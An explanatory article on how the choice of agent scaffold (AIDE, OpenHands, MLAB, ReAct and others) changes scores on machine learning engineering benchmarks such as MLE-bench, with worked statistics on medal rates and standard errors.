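# How machine learning engineering benchmark scores vary with the agent scaffold

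## What a scaffold does and how these benchmarks are scored

Machine learning engineering is the work of using data to build a model that predicts well. It includes preparing the data, choosing a kind of model, training it, finding out why it failed and trying again. Benchmarks of this work give an AI system a set of machine learning problems and grade the results automatically. The system combines a language model with a scaffold. The language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini, takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around it, which assembles the prompts, runs the code that the model writes, stores earlier attempts and ends the run.

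The base model is the language model by itself, and the scaffold is the software around it. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) describes the scaffold as an outer loop that connects the "model backbone" to the environment where its code runs. Other writers call it a "framework" or "harness". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and divides the harness into six jobs: determining what the model observes, assembling its prompt, running the control loop, defining the actions open to it, storing state, and checking results.

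A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested GPT-4o with three scaffolds on the same 75 competitions, and the share of attempts that earned a medal ranged from 0.8% to 8.7% across the scaffolds.

### One task from start to finish

Kaggle is a website that hosts data science competitions, where entrants try to get the best score on a fixed measure. In one competition, the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, entrants receive 159,571 online comments labeled for several kinds of toxicity and must predict the labels of 153,164 more. In the MLE-bench version, the agent starts with a description of the competition, the data files and a page of instructions. It must train a model, run it on the test comments and save the predictions as a CSV file (a plain table) at a given location. The attempt fails if no file is there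 at the end. The scaffold and the base model together determine nearly everything the agent does between reading the instructions and saving the file.

The scaffold first determines what the model reads. A base model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and 159,571 comments do not fit. Some scaffolds show the model a short preview of the data. Others let it open files itself, but one agent that Chan and colleagues tested kept opening files thousands of lines long until they filled its context window. The prompt may also include practical facts. Chan and colleagues made every scaffold give the model its hardware details and, at each turn, the remaining time and number of steps.

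The scaffold also determines which tools the model can use. One scaffold accepts a complete Python script at each step and runs it, while another lets the model choose among a command line, a file editor and a notebook. The scaffold may also kill scripts that exceed a time limit.

Suppose, as at the start of the example in Audran-Reiss and colleagues, that the model's first idea is to continue training an existing neural network (fine-tuning), and the script crashes. The scaffold can return the whole error message or a shortened one, and it can allow one repair or twenty. Chan and colleagues had to alter one scaffold so that the full message reached the model. A script can also run to the end without writing a submission file, and they changed another scaffold to treat such scripts as broken.

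After a few hours there are many attempts, so the scaffold needs a memory rule that determines which ones go back into the prompt. Too much history crowds out the task, but without any history the model may propose the same idea again. Whenever the model writes a new first draft, two of the scaffolds that Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied show it descriptions of its other first drafts so that it tries something different.

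The grader takes one file, so the scaffold must also choose a final answer. It usually does this by holding back some labelled comments from training, scoring every program on them and submitting the best-scoring one. That score only estimates the score on the hidden test data. The difference between the two is called the validation-test gap, and it can lead an agent to discard its best work. When Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o run for 100 hours and graded its current choice every hour, the number of medals sometimes went down.

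Finally, the scaffold determines when a run stops. It can let the model decide when it is finished, or keep prompting it for improvements until time runs out. Models that can decide for themselves often quit early. In Chan and colleagues' test, runs with two of the three scaffolds tended to end early, some within the first few minutes, despite instructions to keep improving the score for the full 24 hours.

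### Two basic designs

The simplest scaffold is the ReAct loop, short for "reason" and "act". The model writes its reasoning, issues a command, sees the output and repeats until it issues a command that submits the answer. The whole attempt forms a single continuous transcript. The model can change its approach at any time, but a bad early decision stays in the transcript, and the loop doesn't require the model to return to a version that worked better.

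Tree search over solutions stores complete programs instead. The model drafts several, then the scaffold repeatedly picks one and asks the model to repair or improve it. Each new version becomes a branch. The rule for picking is the search policy, and the steps that produce new programs (draft, debug, improve) are the operators. AIDE, a tree-search scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, alternates between improving the best working program and debugging a randomly chosen broken one, according to *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of research agents. A failed branch takes time but leaves the other programs intact.

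A scaffold can also combine the two designs. The agent in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a population of programs and hands each round of changes to a separate ReAct loop. A label such as "tree search" or "ReAct" therefore describes only part of a scaffold, and two scaffolds with the same label can differ on every decision in the Jigsaw example.

### The design of MLE-bench

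Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024. Its builders started with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, removed those organised by ordinary users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They rated each competition's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. The 22 rated low take under two hours, the 38 rated medium take between two and ten, and the 15 rated high take more than ten.

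An MLE-bench agent has 24 hours for each attempt, on a machine with one mid-range graphics processor (GPU). It may not look up other people's solutions or write in predictions by hand. It can send its file to a checker as often as it likes, but the checker reports only whether the file is a valid submission (one in a format the grader accepts), not how well it scores. Many Kaggle competitions, by contrast, let human entrants submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard. The agent has to estimate its own progress, so how the scaffold measures validation scores matters a good deal.

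Grading places the file on the competition's final human leaderboard as if the agent had taken part. The cutoffs for medals follow Kaggle's rules and depend on how many teams entered:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |
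| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |

The "plus 0.2%" adds one gold medal for every 500 additional teams. The comparison with humans is approximate. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so for many competitions the builders made a new test set from part of the public training data. Today's agents can also use methods that did not exist when the humans competed.

One pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, and many groups run only some of them. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity competitions, with 158 gigabytes of data against 3.3 terabytes for the full set. OpenAI uses a different set of 30 in its model reports. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), these are "the most interesting and diverse" competitions among those under 50 gigabytes and under ten hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who use the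 same 30, count 5 of low complexity, 20 of medium and 5 of high.

Scores on these sets are not interchangeable. OpenAI's o1-preview model, running in AIDE, won medals in 34.3% of attempts on the low-complexity competitions and in 16.9% over the full 75, which was the best result in the 2024 paper. Scores have since risen substantially. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% on the full set for a newer agent built on newer models, from a single run with 48 hours per competition.

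### From a graded file to a published score

The headline number on MLE-bench is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal. Some researchers prefer the percentile rank, the share of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats. Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculate it as

$$P = \frac{N-R}{N-1} \times 100$$

where $N$ is the number of entries and $R$ is the submission's place, with 1 the best.

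Two agents can be close in percentile rank but far apart in medal rate. In an invented competition with 2,000 teams, bronze goes to the top 200, and the 200th team scored 0.9860. Agent A averages 0.9858, which would place it 220th, at a percentile rank of 89.0. Agent B averages 0.9862, which would place it 180th, at 91.0. If each agent's scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.0004, agent A clears the cutoff in about 31% of its runs and agent B in about 69%, so their medal rates differ by about 38 points while their percentile ranks differ by 2.

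Real competitions come close to this. The benchmark's public repository, *MLE-Bench*, lists three with "crowded" leaderboards, where the top score and the median are very close. All three, including Jigsaw, are among the 22 competitions in Lite. The threshold can also hide progress. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that an agent that climbs from the 5th percentile to the 55th on a hard task has improved a lot, but its medal rate stays the same.

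The same agent's score varies from run to run, so researchers repeat the test. Each independent run of an agent on a task is called a seed, and the repository recommends at least three. The standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number, and it estimates the typical size of the chance error in the average. If an agent wins medals in 20, 23 and 26 of the 75 competitions over three seeds, its medal rates are 26.7%, 30.7% and 34.7%, the average is 30.7%, and the standard error is 2.3 points.

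However, published standard errors do not all measure the same thing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a 24-hour medal rate of 72.2% with a standard error of 4.7 points for their own best agent, and 64.4% with a standard error of 1.1 points for a rival, AIBuildAI. The larger error matches a calculation that treats all 90 attempts (30 tasks, three seeds) as separate draws, so it includes the differences between easy and hard tasks. The smaller error matches a calculation from three overall averages, which excludes those differences. Comparing the two errors directly would make the rival's result look about four times as precise.

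How repeated runs are combined into a score matters even more. An agent that wins a medal in one of three seeds has a medal rate of 33% on that task, but it scores 100% if one medal is enough. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper on a long-running research agent, reports both figures and treats the second as descriptive only. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when one success in eight attempts was enough. GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one.

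### Ways of measuring a scaffold's effect

Researchers have approached the question with five kinds of evidence:

- Swaps of whole scaffolds hold the base model and the tasks fixed and replace all the software around the model, so they show how large the gap can get without identifying the feature behind it.
- Ablations remove or change one component at a time, as Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, did with search policies and operators, and they can tie a gain to a feature, at least inside the scaffold where the test took place.
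- Leaderboard records show what scores particular combinations have reached, though two entries often differ in base model, scaffold and running time all at once.
- Evaluator checks, in which an organisation that tests models compares its standard scaffold with an alternative, can reveal whether weak elicitation (too little effort to get a model to show what it can do) has held a score down.
- Variance estimates use many repeated runs to divide the spread of scores among scaffold, model, task and chance, and so can show whether a gap is larger than luck would produce.

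## GPT-4o in three scaffolds on MLE-bench

In the October 2024 paper that introduced MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues ran the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in three open-source scaffolds: AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB. They wanted to pick the best available scaffold before comparing models. GPT-4o won medals with AIDE about twice as often as with OpenHands and about eleven times as often as with MLAB.

Chan and colleagues changed the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same, and they published enough detail to show what else differed between the three scaffolds. This makes the experiment still useful, although its models are long superseded.

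### How AIDE works

AIDE comes from the company Weco AI. Its developers, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine learning engineering as an optimization problem. Among all the programs that could solve the task, the agent looks for

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible programs and $h(s)$ is the score of program $s$, for instance its accuracy on training data that the program held back. The score depends only on the program itself, whatever path led to it. AIDE can therefore store programs separately, compare them by a single number and go back to any of them. A run goes as follows:

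1. The model writes a brief plan and then a complete Python program in a single file. AIDE repeats this until it has a set number of first drafts.
2. AIDE runs each program. A second language model reads the output and returns two things, according to Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*: whether the program failed, and what validation score it reached.
3. If any broken programs have repairs left in their allowance, AIDE picks one at random, as *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) explains, and sends it back to the model with the error log.
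4. Otherwise AIDE takes the working program with the best score and asks the model for exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that the effect of the change is measurable.
5. When time or steps run out, AIDE submits the program with the best validation score.

Suppose that on the toxic-comment task AIDE has three drafts. Two work, with validation scores of 0.961 and 0.974, and the third crashed. AIDE has the model repair the third, which then scores 0.970. Next it asks for one change to the 0.974 program. If the changed version scores 0.972, the 0.974 program is still the best and remains the starting point for the next change. (These scores are invented.)

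A fixed rule, rather than the model, determines all of these choices, including which program to work on and whether to stop. Each prompt contains the chosen program, a short preview of the data and a summary of earlier attempts (their scores, settings and debugging hints) rather than the whole history, so the hundredth prompt need not be much longer than the tenth.

Chan and colleagues set AIDE's probability of debugging to 1 and its maximum debugging depth to 20. With these settings, AIDE always repaired broken programs first and could try up to 20 repairs in a row on a single faulty idea. A script could run for nine hours before AIDE stopped it.

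### How CodeActAgent and MLAB work

OpenHands is a general platform for software agents, and the experiment used its default agent, CodeActAgent. *OpenHands*, the paper by the platform's developers (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes an agent as a function that the platform calls repeatedly. On each call, the function combines the instructions with the full history of earlier actions and results, sends them to the model and turns the reply into one action. The action can be a shell command, Python code in a notebook, a browser command, a message to the user or a signal that the work is done. The platform carries out the action in an isolated container and adds the result to the history.

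*Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025) describes this scaffold as a single ReAct loop with a very open set of actions. The loop ends when the model issues the finish action, reaches a limit or hits an error. It has no counterpart to AIDE's stored programs. If the model trains a good classifier at step 40 and makes it worse at step 60, it has to detect the problem and restore the earlier version, because the grader takes whatever file is in the submission folder at the end.

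MLAB is Chan and colleagues' name for ResearchAgent, which Qian Huang and colleagues built for an earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench. It is also a ReAct loop, but its tools are more specialised. They include tools for listing files, reading a long file in blocks, editing a script and ending the run ("Final Answer"). The tools also pass some of their work to a language model. The main model, the model that edits scripts and a "fast" model are set separately, and all three were set to GPT-4o. Another function summarises long results piece by piece.

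MLAB comes from MLAgentBench, which gives the agent a simple working solution and counts a success when the agent improves on it by at least 10%. MLE-bench provides no starting program, so agents in MLAB had to write the first solution themselves. This may have hurt MLAB's results, although nobody tested that. Researchers continued to use MLAB, and the best agent in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from machine learning research competitions, ran in it.

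### Medals and valid submissions

The results for GPT-4o, in percent of all attempts with one standard error, were:

| | AIDE | OpenHands | MLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a submission file | 70.7 ± 0.9 | 59.1 ± 3.3 | 65.6 ± 2.5 |
| Valid submission | 54.9 ± 1.0 | 52.0 ± 3.3 | 44.3 ± 2.6 |
| Above the human median | 14.4 ± 0.7 | 7.1 ± 1.7 | 1.9 ± 0.7 |
| Gold medal | 5.0 ± 0.4 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |
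| Any medal | 8.7 ± 0.5 | 4.4 ± 1.4 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

A scaffold can miss a medal because it fails to submit a valid file or because the predictions in a valid file are mediocre. Dividing the medal rate by the rate of valid submissions removes the effect of invalid files. AIDE won about 16 medals per 100 valid submissions, OpenHands about 8.5 and MLAB about 2.

Most of the gap therefore comes from the quality of the solutions. If OpenHands and MLAB had produced valid files as often as AIDE, and the same share of each scaffold's valid files had won medals as before, OpenHands' medal rate would have risen only from 4.4% to 4.6%, and MLAB's from 0.8% to 1.0%.

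Dividing by valid files can mislead, because the three scaffolds may not have produced them in the same competitions. A scaffold that gets valid files mainly in easy competitions will look better per file than it is. But the pattern does not depend on the medal cutoff. AIDE also beat the human median about twice as often as OpenHands and won gold nearly twice as often.

The gap is far from even across types of problem. On tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), GPT-4o won medals in 18.8 ± 2.2% of attempts in AIDE and 20.0 ± 7.4% in OpenHands. On text classification OpenHands was ahead, with 8.6 ± 4.8% against 1.2 ± 0.6%. AIDE built its lead elsewhere:

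| Type of problem | AIDE | OpenHands | MLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 29.9 ± 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image regression | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Audio classification | 19.8 ± 3.7 | 9.1 ± 9.1 | 0.0 |
| Sequence to sequence | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image classification | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 2.0 | 0.0 |

Some of these categories contain only a few competitions, and OpenHands had far fewer attempts than AIDE, so its zeros are weak evidence. Still, the overall factor of two averages some problems where AIDE was far ahead with others where it had no visible advantage.

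### How certain the gap is

The standard error of a difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. For AIDE and OpenHands that is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.4^2} \approx 1.5$$

percentage points. The difference of 4.3 points is nearly three times as large, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap is much less certain, since a 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 7.2 points.

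Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from OpenHands. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with 36 seeds (2,700 attempts) in AIDE but only three (225 attempts) in OpenHands, whose 4.4% medal rate therefore represents ten medals. MLAB won even fewer. Its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of attempts out of 225, but they do out of 375, which suggests five seeds rather than the three reported in the paper. If so, MLAB won three medals.

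With so few medals, small changes in the count noticeably change the headline score. The benchmark's public leaderboard now lists the same three combinations at 8.63%, 4.89% and 1.60%. The paper also contains a second set of figures, with totals of 8.6%, 5.1% and 1.3% in its breakdown by complexity. As of April 2025, Chan and colleagues presented this second set in the repository as the paper's main results.

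The changes are unexplained, but the arithmetic suggests that they come from counting different attempts. For OpenHands, 4.89% is 11 medals out of 225, one more than before. For MLAB, 1.60% is 6 out of 375. The 5.1% for OpenHands seems to come from a larger pool, probably with more attempts at some competitions than others. If all 75 competitions had equal weight, the rates for low, medium and high complexity (11.5%, 2.2% and 1.9%) would average 4.9% rather than 5.1%.

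The choice of figures hardly affects the comparison between AIDE and OpenHands, where the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.8. The ratio between AIDE and MLAB drops from about 11 to about 5 because of a difference of roughly three medals. It is therefore safe to say that AIDE scores several times higher than MLAB, but "eleven times" is too precise.

The listed error for OpenHands also shrank, from 1.4 to 0.44 points, although only one medal had been added. This seems to be because the error was calculated from three overall averages (4, 4 and 3 medals) instead of 225 separate draws. Three averages are too few to measure a spread reliably, so the smaller error doesn't mean that OpenHands's score is known more precisely.

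### The scaffold gap beside the model gap

Chan and colleagues chose AIDE and ran three more models in it. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9 ± 1.1% of attempts, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6 ± 1.8%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0 ± 1.0%.

Switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview in AIDE multiplied the medal rate by 1.9, about as much as switching GPT-4o from OpenHands to AIDE (2.0). In percentage points, moving GPT-4o from MLAB to AIDE raised the rate by 7.9, about as much as replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE (8.2). The scaffold can also reverse the order of two models. GPT-4o scored well above Llama 3.1 when both ran in AIDE, but GPT-4o in MLAB scored below Llama 3.1 in AIDE.

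Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE raised the share of valid submissions from 54.9% to 82.8%, and medals per 100 valid submissions from about 16 to about 20. The better model therefore helped mostly by producing valid submissions more often, whereas the better scaffold helped mostly by producing better solutions. The contrast is probably somewhat weaker than it appears, since o1-preview's additional valid submissions may have come in harder competitions, where medals are rare.

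AIDE's second language model, which reads the output of each program, was GPT-4o in every run because that step relied on a feature of OpenAI's interface. Chan and colleagues expected little effect because the step is mainly about formatting. But this model also determines which programs count as broken and what scores they get, and AIDE's rule uses both. The runs with Claude and Llama were therefore partly GPT-4o runs, which makes the comparison of models less clear. The comparison of scaffolds doesn't have this problem, since GPT-4o was the main model there too.

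A more serious limit is that only GPT-4o ran in all three scaffolds. Chan and colleagues ran six of the twelve possible combinations of four models and three scaffolds. Their results therefore cannot show whether some models gain more than others from a given scaffold (a model-scaffold interaction). For example, AIDE's fixed rule might add little for a model that manages its own work well but help a weaker one more.

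Jiang and colleagues correctly write that AIDE won twice as many medals as OpenHands with GPT-4o, but their claim that "the gap widens even further" with o1-preview goes beyond these data. The benchmark paper has no run of o1-preview in OpenHands. The wider gap is between o1-preview in AIDE and GPT-4o in OpenHands, so it mixes the effect of the scaffold with that of the model.

### Why AIDE did better

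Chan and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and offer several explanations. They did not test these explanations by changing one feature at a time, but some of their other results are relevant.

The MLE-bench paper emphasizes early stopping most in explaining the differences between scaffolds. MLAB and OpenHands runs tended to end early, while AIDE kept asking for improvements until it ran out of time or reached its maximum number of programs. This fits the split between the validity and the quality of submissions, because an agent that stops after its first working program has a valid file but misses the later improvements.

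How much early stopping lowered the scores depends on when the runs ended. In the 100-hour test of GPT-4o in AIDE, a significant number of medals came in the first couple of hours, and the medal rate then rose slowly to 11.8%. An agent that stopped after ten minutes would miss most of these medals, while one that stopped after six hours would miss few. Chan and colleagues do not report how long the OpenHands and MLAB runs lasted. They could have used those times to grade AIDE's best program at the same points in its runs and see how much of the gap in scores remained.

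The modified description of MLAB's "Final Answer" tool told the model not to use the tool until it had exhausted all ways of improving its solution, but MLAB still tended to stop early and came last. AIDE avoids early stopping by never offering the model a way to stop.

The three scaffolds had equal time limits but used different amounts of computation, because OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early while AIDE kept working. AIDE also uses a lot of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). With o1-preview, one pass over the 75 competitions took 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, or about 1.7 million and 0.2 million per competition. There are no such figures for OpenHands or MLAB. Part of AIDE's advantage may come from making more attempts, which any scaffold could do if it kept going. Still, it is useful to have a scaffold that reliably works for the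 full 24 hours.

Full context windows may also explain some of the difference in scores. MLAB kept filling its window with long files. Chan and colleagues limited several of its tools, for example by cutting off file listings after 10,000 characters, but they expected other failures to remain. Jiang and colleagues argue that a ReAct agent's growing history will eventually fill the window, and that AIDE avoids this by using summaries. OpenHands plausibly has the same weakness as other ReAct agents, but it should matter most in long runs, and many OpenHands runs were short. AIDE was also susceptible to overlong context, since its data previews needed trimming.

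Finally, AIDE was the only one of the three scaffolds designed for Kaggle competitions. Its developers had tested it with GPT-4 Turbo on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, and it beat 51% of human entrants on average. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, beat 32% with the same model. If AIDE's lead on MLE-bench came from knowledge of such competitions, it should be largest on tabular data, but that is one of the categories where AIDE and OpenHands were level.

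AIDE's lead also doesn't seem to depend on telling the model that it is in a Kaggle competition. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 task descriptions to hide where they came from, and gave AIDE an option to hide references to Kaggle. GPT-4o in AIDE scored 8.4 ± 1.0% on the rewritten tasks and 8.5 ± 0.6% on the originals.

The remaining part of the "built for Kaggle" explanation is that AIDE's structure matches the task. Every MLE-bench task has one file to submit and one number to improve, and a program's score does not depend on what the agent did before. AIDE's design assumes all of this, but OpenHands' design cannot, because it must also handle tasks such as fixing software bugs and browsing the web.

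### Unequal preparation

The three scaffolds did not start from equal positions. In the repository's page on its agents, *Agents*, the team writes that it "slightly modified each agent to elicit better capabilities". The paper's appendix shows that the changes differed a good deal in kind:

| | AIDE | OpenHands | MLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool descriptions | More emphasis on a valid submission file | No scaffold-specific change | Warning against ending early |
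| Checking the submission | Programs without a file count as broken; choice of the final program considers the file | No change | New tool for checking the file |
| Long inputs | Shorter data previews | No change | Limits on three functions |
| Errors | Retries for a busy model service; stricter output format | No change | Retries, full error messages, one bug fix |
| Container | No special change | Access to the GPU and full disk; 100 GiB of memory | No special change |

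Apart from the instructions and reminders that all three scaffolds received, Chan and colleagues did not change OpenHands's tools or behaviour. They made several changes to AIDE aimed at the most common failure, finishing without a valid file.

These changes probably helped AIDE, but they are unlikely to account for its whole lead over OpenHands. About 16% of AIDE's valid submissions earned medals. At that rate, AIDE's overall medal rate would have fallen to OpenHands's 4.4% only if the share of its attempts that produced valid submissions had dropped to 28%, half the actual share. This assumes that the lost submissions would have been of average quality.

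Nobody knows what similar work on OpenHands would have achieved. One obvious change would have been to discourage the agent from finishing early, as was done with MLAB. In a 2025 ICLR talk, Chan and colleagues warned that agents don't "just work", that their scaffolds and instructions need repeated adjustment, and that it is easy to underestimate a model's ability. By that standard, 4.4% is a score for OpenHands with little adjustment, and a poor guide to what GPT-4o could have done in a well-adjusted ReAct loop.

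OpenHands may also have had less memory than the other two agents. It runs its own container inside the benchmark's container, and its memory allowance was 100 GiB, about a quarter of the machine's 440 GB. All three agents sometimes ran commands that overloaded memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run. A lower memory limit would make this more frequent with large datasets. Chan and colleagues did not count these failures by scaffold or test different amounts of memory. They did vary the number of GPUs for GPT-4o in AIDE, which scored 9.1 ± 1.0% with none, 8.7 ± 0.5% with one and 10.2 ± 2.0% with two. AIDE was not sensitive to the number of GPUs, but that is little evidence of how memory affected OpenHands.

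Chan and colleagues give two different step limits for AIDE. In the main text, they give a maximum of 500 programs and describe the 5,000 allowed in the 100-hour test as a tenfold increase. In the appendix, they list 2,000 steps for AIDE, 2,000 for MLAB and 500 for OpenHands. The discrepancy would rarely matter, since 500 programs in 24 hours is about one every three minutes, and training a model often takes longer than that.

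The step limit could matter more for OpenHands, because its steps are much smaller. An AIDE step writes, runs and scores a complete program, while an OpenHands step may only list the contents of a folder. An OpenHands run that did not stop early could therefore use up its 500 steps long before the 24 hours ended.

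## Scaffold swaps on other engineering and research benchmarks

AIDE's design suits MLE-bench, where each task has one submission file and one score. It is less suited to some of the work in other benchmarks, such as fixing a bug that spans several files or improving a published method in its original codebase. AIDE's lead on MLE-bench only partly carries over to these benchmarks. With the same model in each scaffold, AIDE beat OpenHands on one benchmark, tied with a simple ReAct loop on another and lost to MLAB on a third. In a comparison that used two models, each did best with a different scaffold.

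### AIDE on other engineering tasks

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest repeat of the MLE-bench experiment on *TimeSeriesGym*, their benchmark of 34 challenges with time series (measurements ordered in time, such as heart signals or daily sales). Some challenges are Kaggle competitions, and others involve tasks such as translating a program from one machine learning library to another. Cai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in AIDE and in OpenHands on six of the challenges, with three seeds and a limit of four hours and 50 steps per attempt.

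GPT-4.1 made a valid submission in 66.7% of attempts with AIDE and 44.4% with OpenHands, a gap of 22 points with a standard error of about 15. It made a "reasonable" submission in 27.8% of attempts with AIDE and 11.1% with OpenHands. On Kaggle challenges, "reasonable" means above the human median, and elsewhere it means a genuine attempt at the task. The reasonable-submission rate was 2.5 times as high with AIDE, a ratio similar to the one on MLE-bench, but each scaffold had only 18 attempts, so this is a comparison of five submissions with two.

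The step limit probably helped AIDE, because each of its steps covers much more work than an OpenHands step. Cai and colleagues tried higher limits only with AIDE, so it is untested whether OpenHands would have caught up. For AIDE, doubling the time and steps gave 72.2% valid submissions and tripling them gave 61.1%, which is not a consistent improvement.

Cai and colleagues also report that both scaffolds work poorly on large code repositories. AIDE tries to write the whole solution in one step and has a fixed set of actions, so the model focuses on irrelevant files. OpenHands lets the model work through a repository in many small steps, but the model tends to commit to one approach and not revisit it.

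*ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) tests agents on 30 everyday development tasks, such as downloading a dataset, finding out why a training run produces invalid numbers, and adding a component to an existing neural network. An agent either passes or fails each task. OpenHands' best score was 50%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AIDE passed 17% with GPT-4o, which was used because o1 was too expensive. Because the models differed, the gap can't be attributed to the scaffolds alone.

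A plain ReAct loop, which Padigela and colleagues ran with both models, allows a fairer comparison:

| Base model | ReAct | OpenHands | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 30 | 15 of 30 | not run |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 30 | not run | 5 of 30 |

With the model held fixed, switching scaffolds changed the number of tasks passed by at most one, while switching models inside ReAct changed it by nine. With Claude, OpenHands passed every task that ReAct passed, plus one that involved long training logs. With GPT-4o, AIDE and ReAct each passed five tasks, but only three were the same. Each setup ran each task only once.

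AIDE was poorly suited to the tasks. It is built to output a metric and a program, but many of the tasks ask for other things, such as a saved model or a repaired repository, which Padigela and colleagues had to collect from AIDE's working folder. Every agent failed all six of the tasks that most resemble MLE-bench, which ask the agent to improve a model's performance, so those tasks could not be used to compare the scaffolds. *MLRC-Bench* left AIDE out of its experiments on the grounds that it was too closely tailored to single-file solutions and tables of predictions, and that its tree search would need careful adaptation to work on whole repositories.

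On the third benchmark, the MLE-bench order turned upside down. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, ran DeepSeek-V3.1 in MLAB, CodeAct (the agent design used in OpenHands) and AIDE. They used ten hard tasks, mostly from research competitions, such as predicting which molecules might become medicines. Each scaffold had three runs of up to 12 hours per task, and the best one counted. Scores are relative to the best known human solution:

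| | MLAB | CodeAct | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions, out of 30 runs | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Average shortfall over all ten tasks (no valid submission = 100%) | 62% | 81% | 82% |
| Average shortfall on the three tasks that all three scaffolds completed | 37% | 43% | 48% |

On InnoGym, MLAB's advantage over AIDE is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 37. Zhang and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the ten tasks, so it reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from random variation between runs. They suspect that CodeAct and AIDE handle complicated file structures and tools less well. The number of valid submissions is consistent with this explanation, since much of MLAB's lead came from producing valid files more often. On MLE-bench, MLAB lost mainly because its valid files contained poor solutions.

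Runs ended after 12 hours or as soon as the agent completed a submission, which may also have affected the results. Continuing to improve a working solution is one of AIDE's main strengths, and this rule may have left it little room to do so. Zhang and colleagues also ran all three scaffolds in their own software environment, so the scaffolds may differ slightly from the versions Chan and colleagues tested.

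CodeAct's performance depended heavily on the task. It failed on both of the brain-signal tasks but did well on another of the ten tasks, which asks for circles packed into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. CodeAct reached 2.627, close to the best known value of 2.635, while AIDE reached about 2.39 and MLAB about 2.21. When Zhang and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model, the results ranged only from 2.40 with DeepSeek-V3.1 to 2.49 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the scaffold mattered more on this problem than the choice among three strong models.

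### Two models with different best scaffolds

All the matched comparisons so far test one model at a time or leave gaps in the grid. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides complete grids for two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B. The paper is about training, but it also reports the models' results before that training. The scaffolds on MLE-bench Lite were ReAct, AIDE and AIRA, Toledo and colleagues' search scaffold. The other benchmark, MLE-Dojo, has 62 further Kaggle-style tasks and its own scaffold, MLE-Agent. MLE-Dojo's score is close to the percentile rank.

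| Benchmark and scaffold | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite, ReAct (medal rate) | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| MLE-bench Lite, AIDE (medal rate) | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| MLE-bench Lite, AIRA (medal rate) | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| MLE-Dojo, MLE-Agent (score) | 9.6 | 29.1 |
| MLE-Dojo, AIDE (score) | 37.7 | 26.0 |

AIDE is the best scaffold for the 14B model on both benchmarks, and it is not the best for the 30B model on either. The ranking of the models changes too. Someone who tested only with AIDE would conclude that the 14B model is better at this work, and someone who tested only with MLE-Agent would conclude that the 30B model is about three times as good. (The larger model is less dominant than its name suggests, since it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.)

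The MLE-bench Lite results are weak evidence. Each of the 22 competitions counts for 4.5 percentage points, and the medal rates are consistent with a single run per competition. The 14B model won six medals in AIDE and two in AIRA, while the 30B model won three in AIDE and four in AIRA. One or two lucky runs could change the order.

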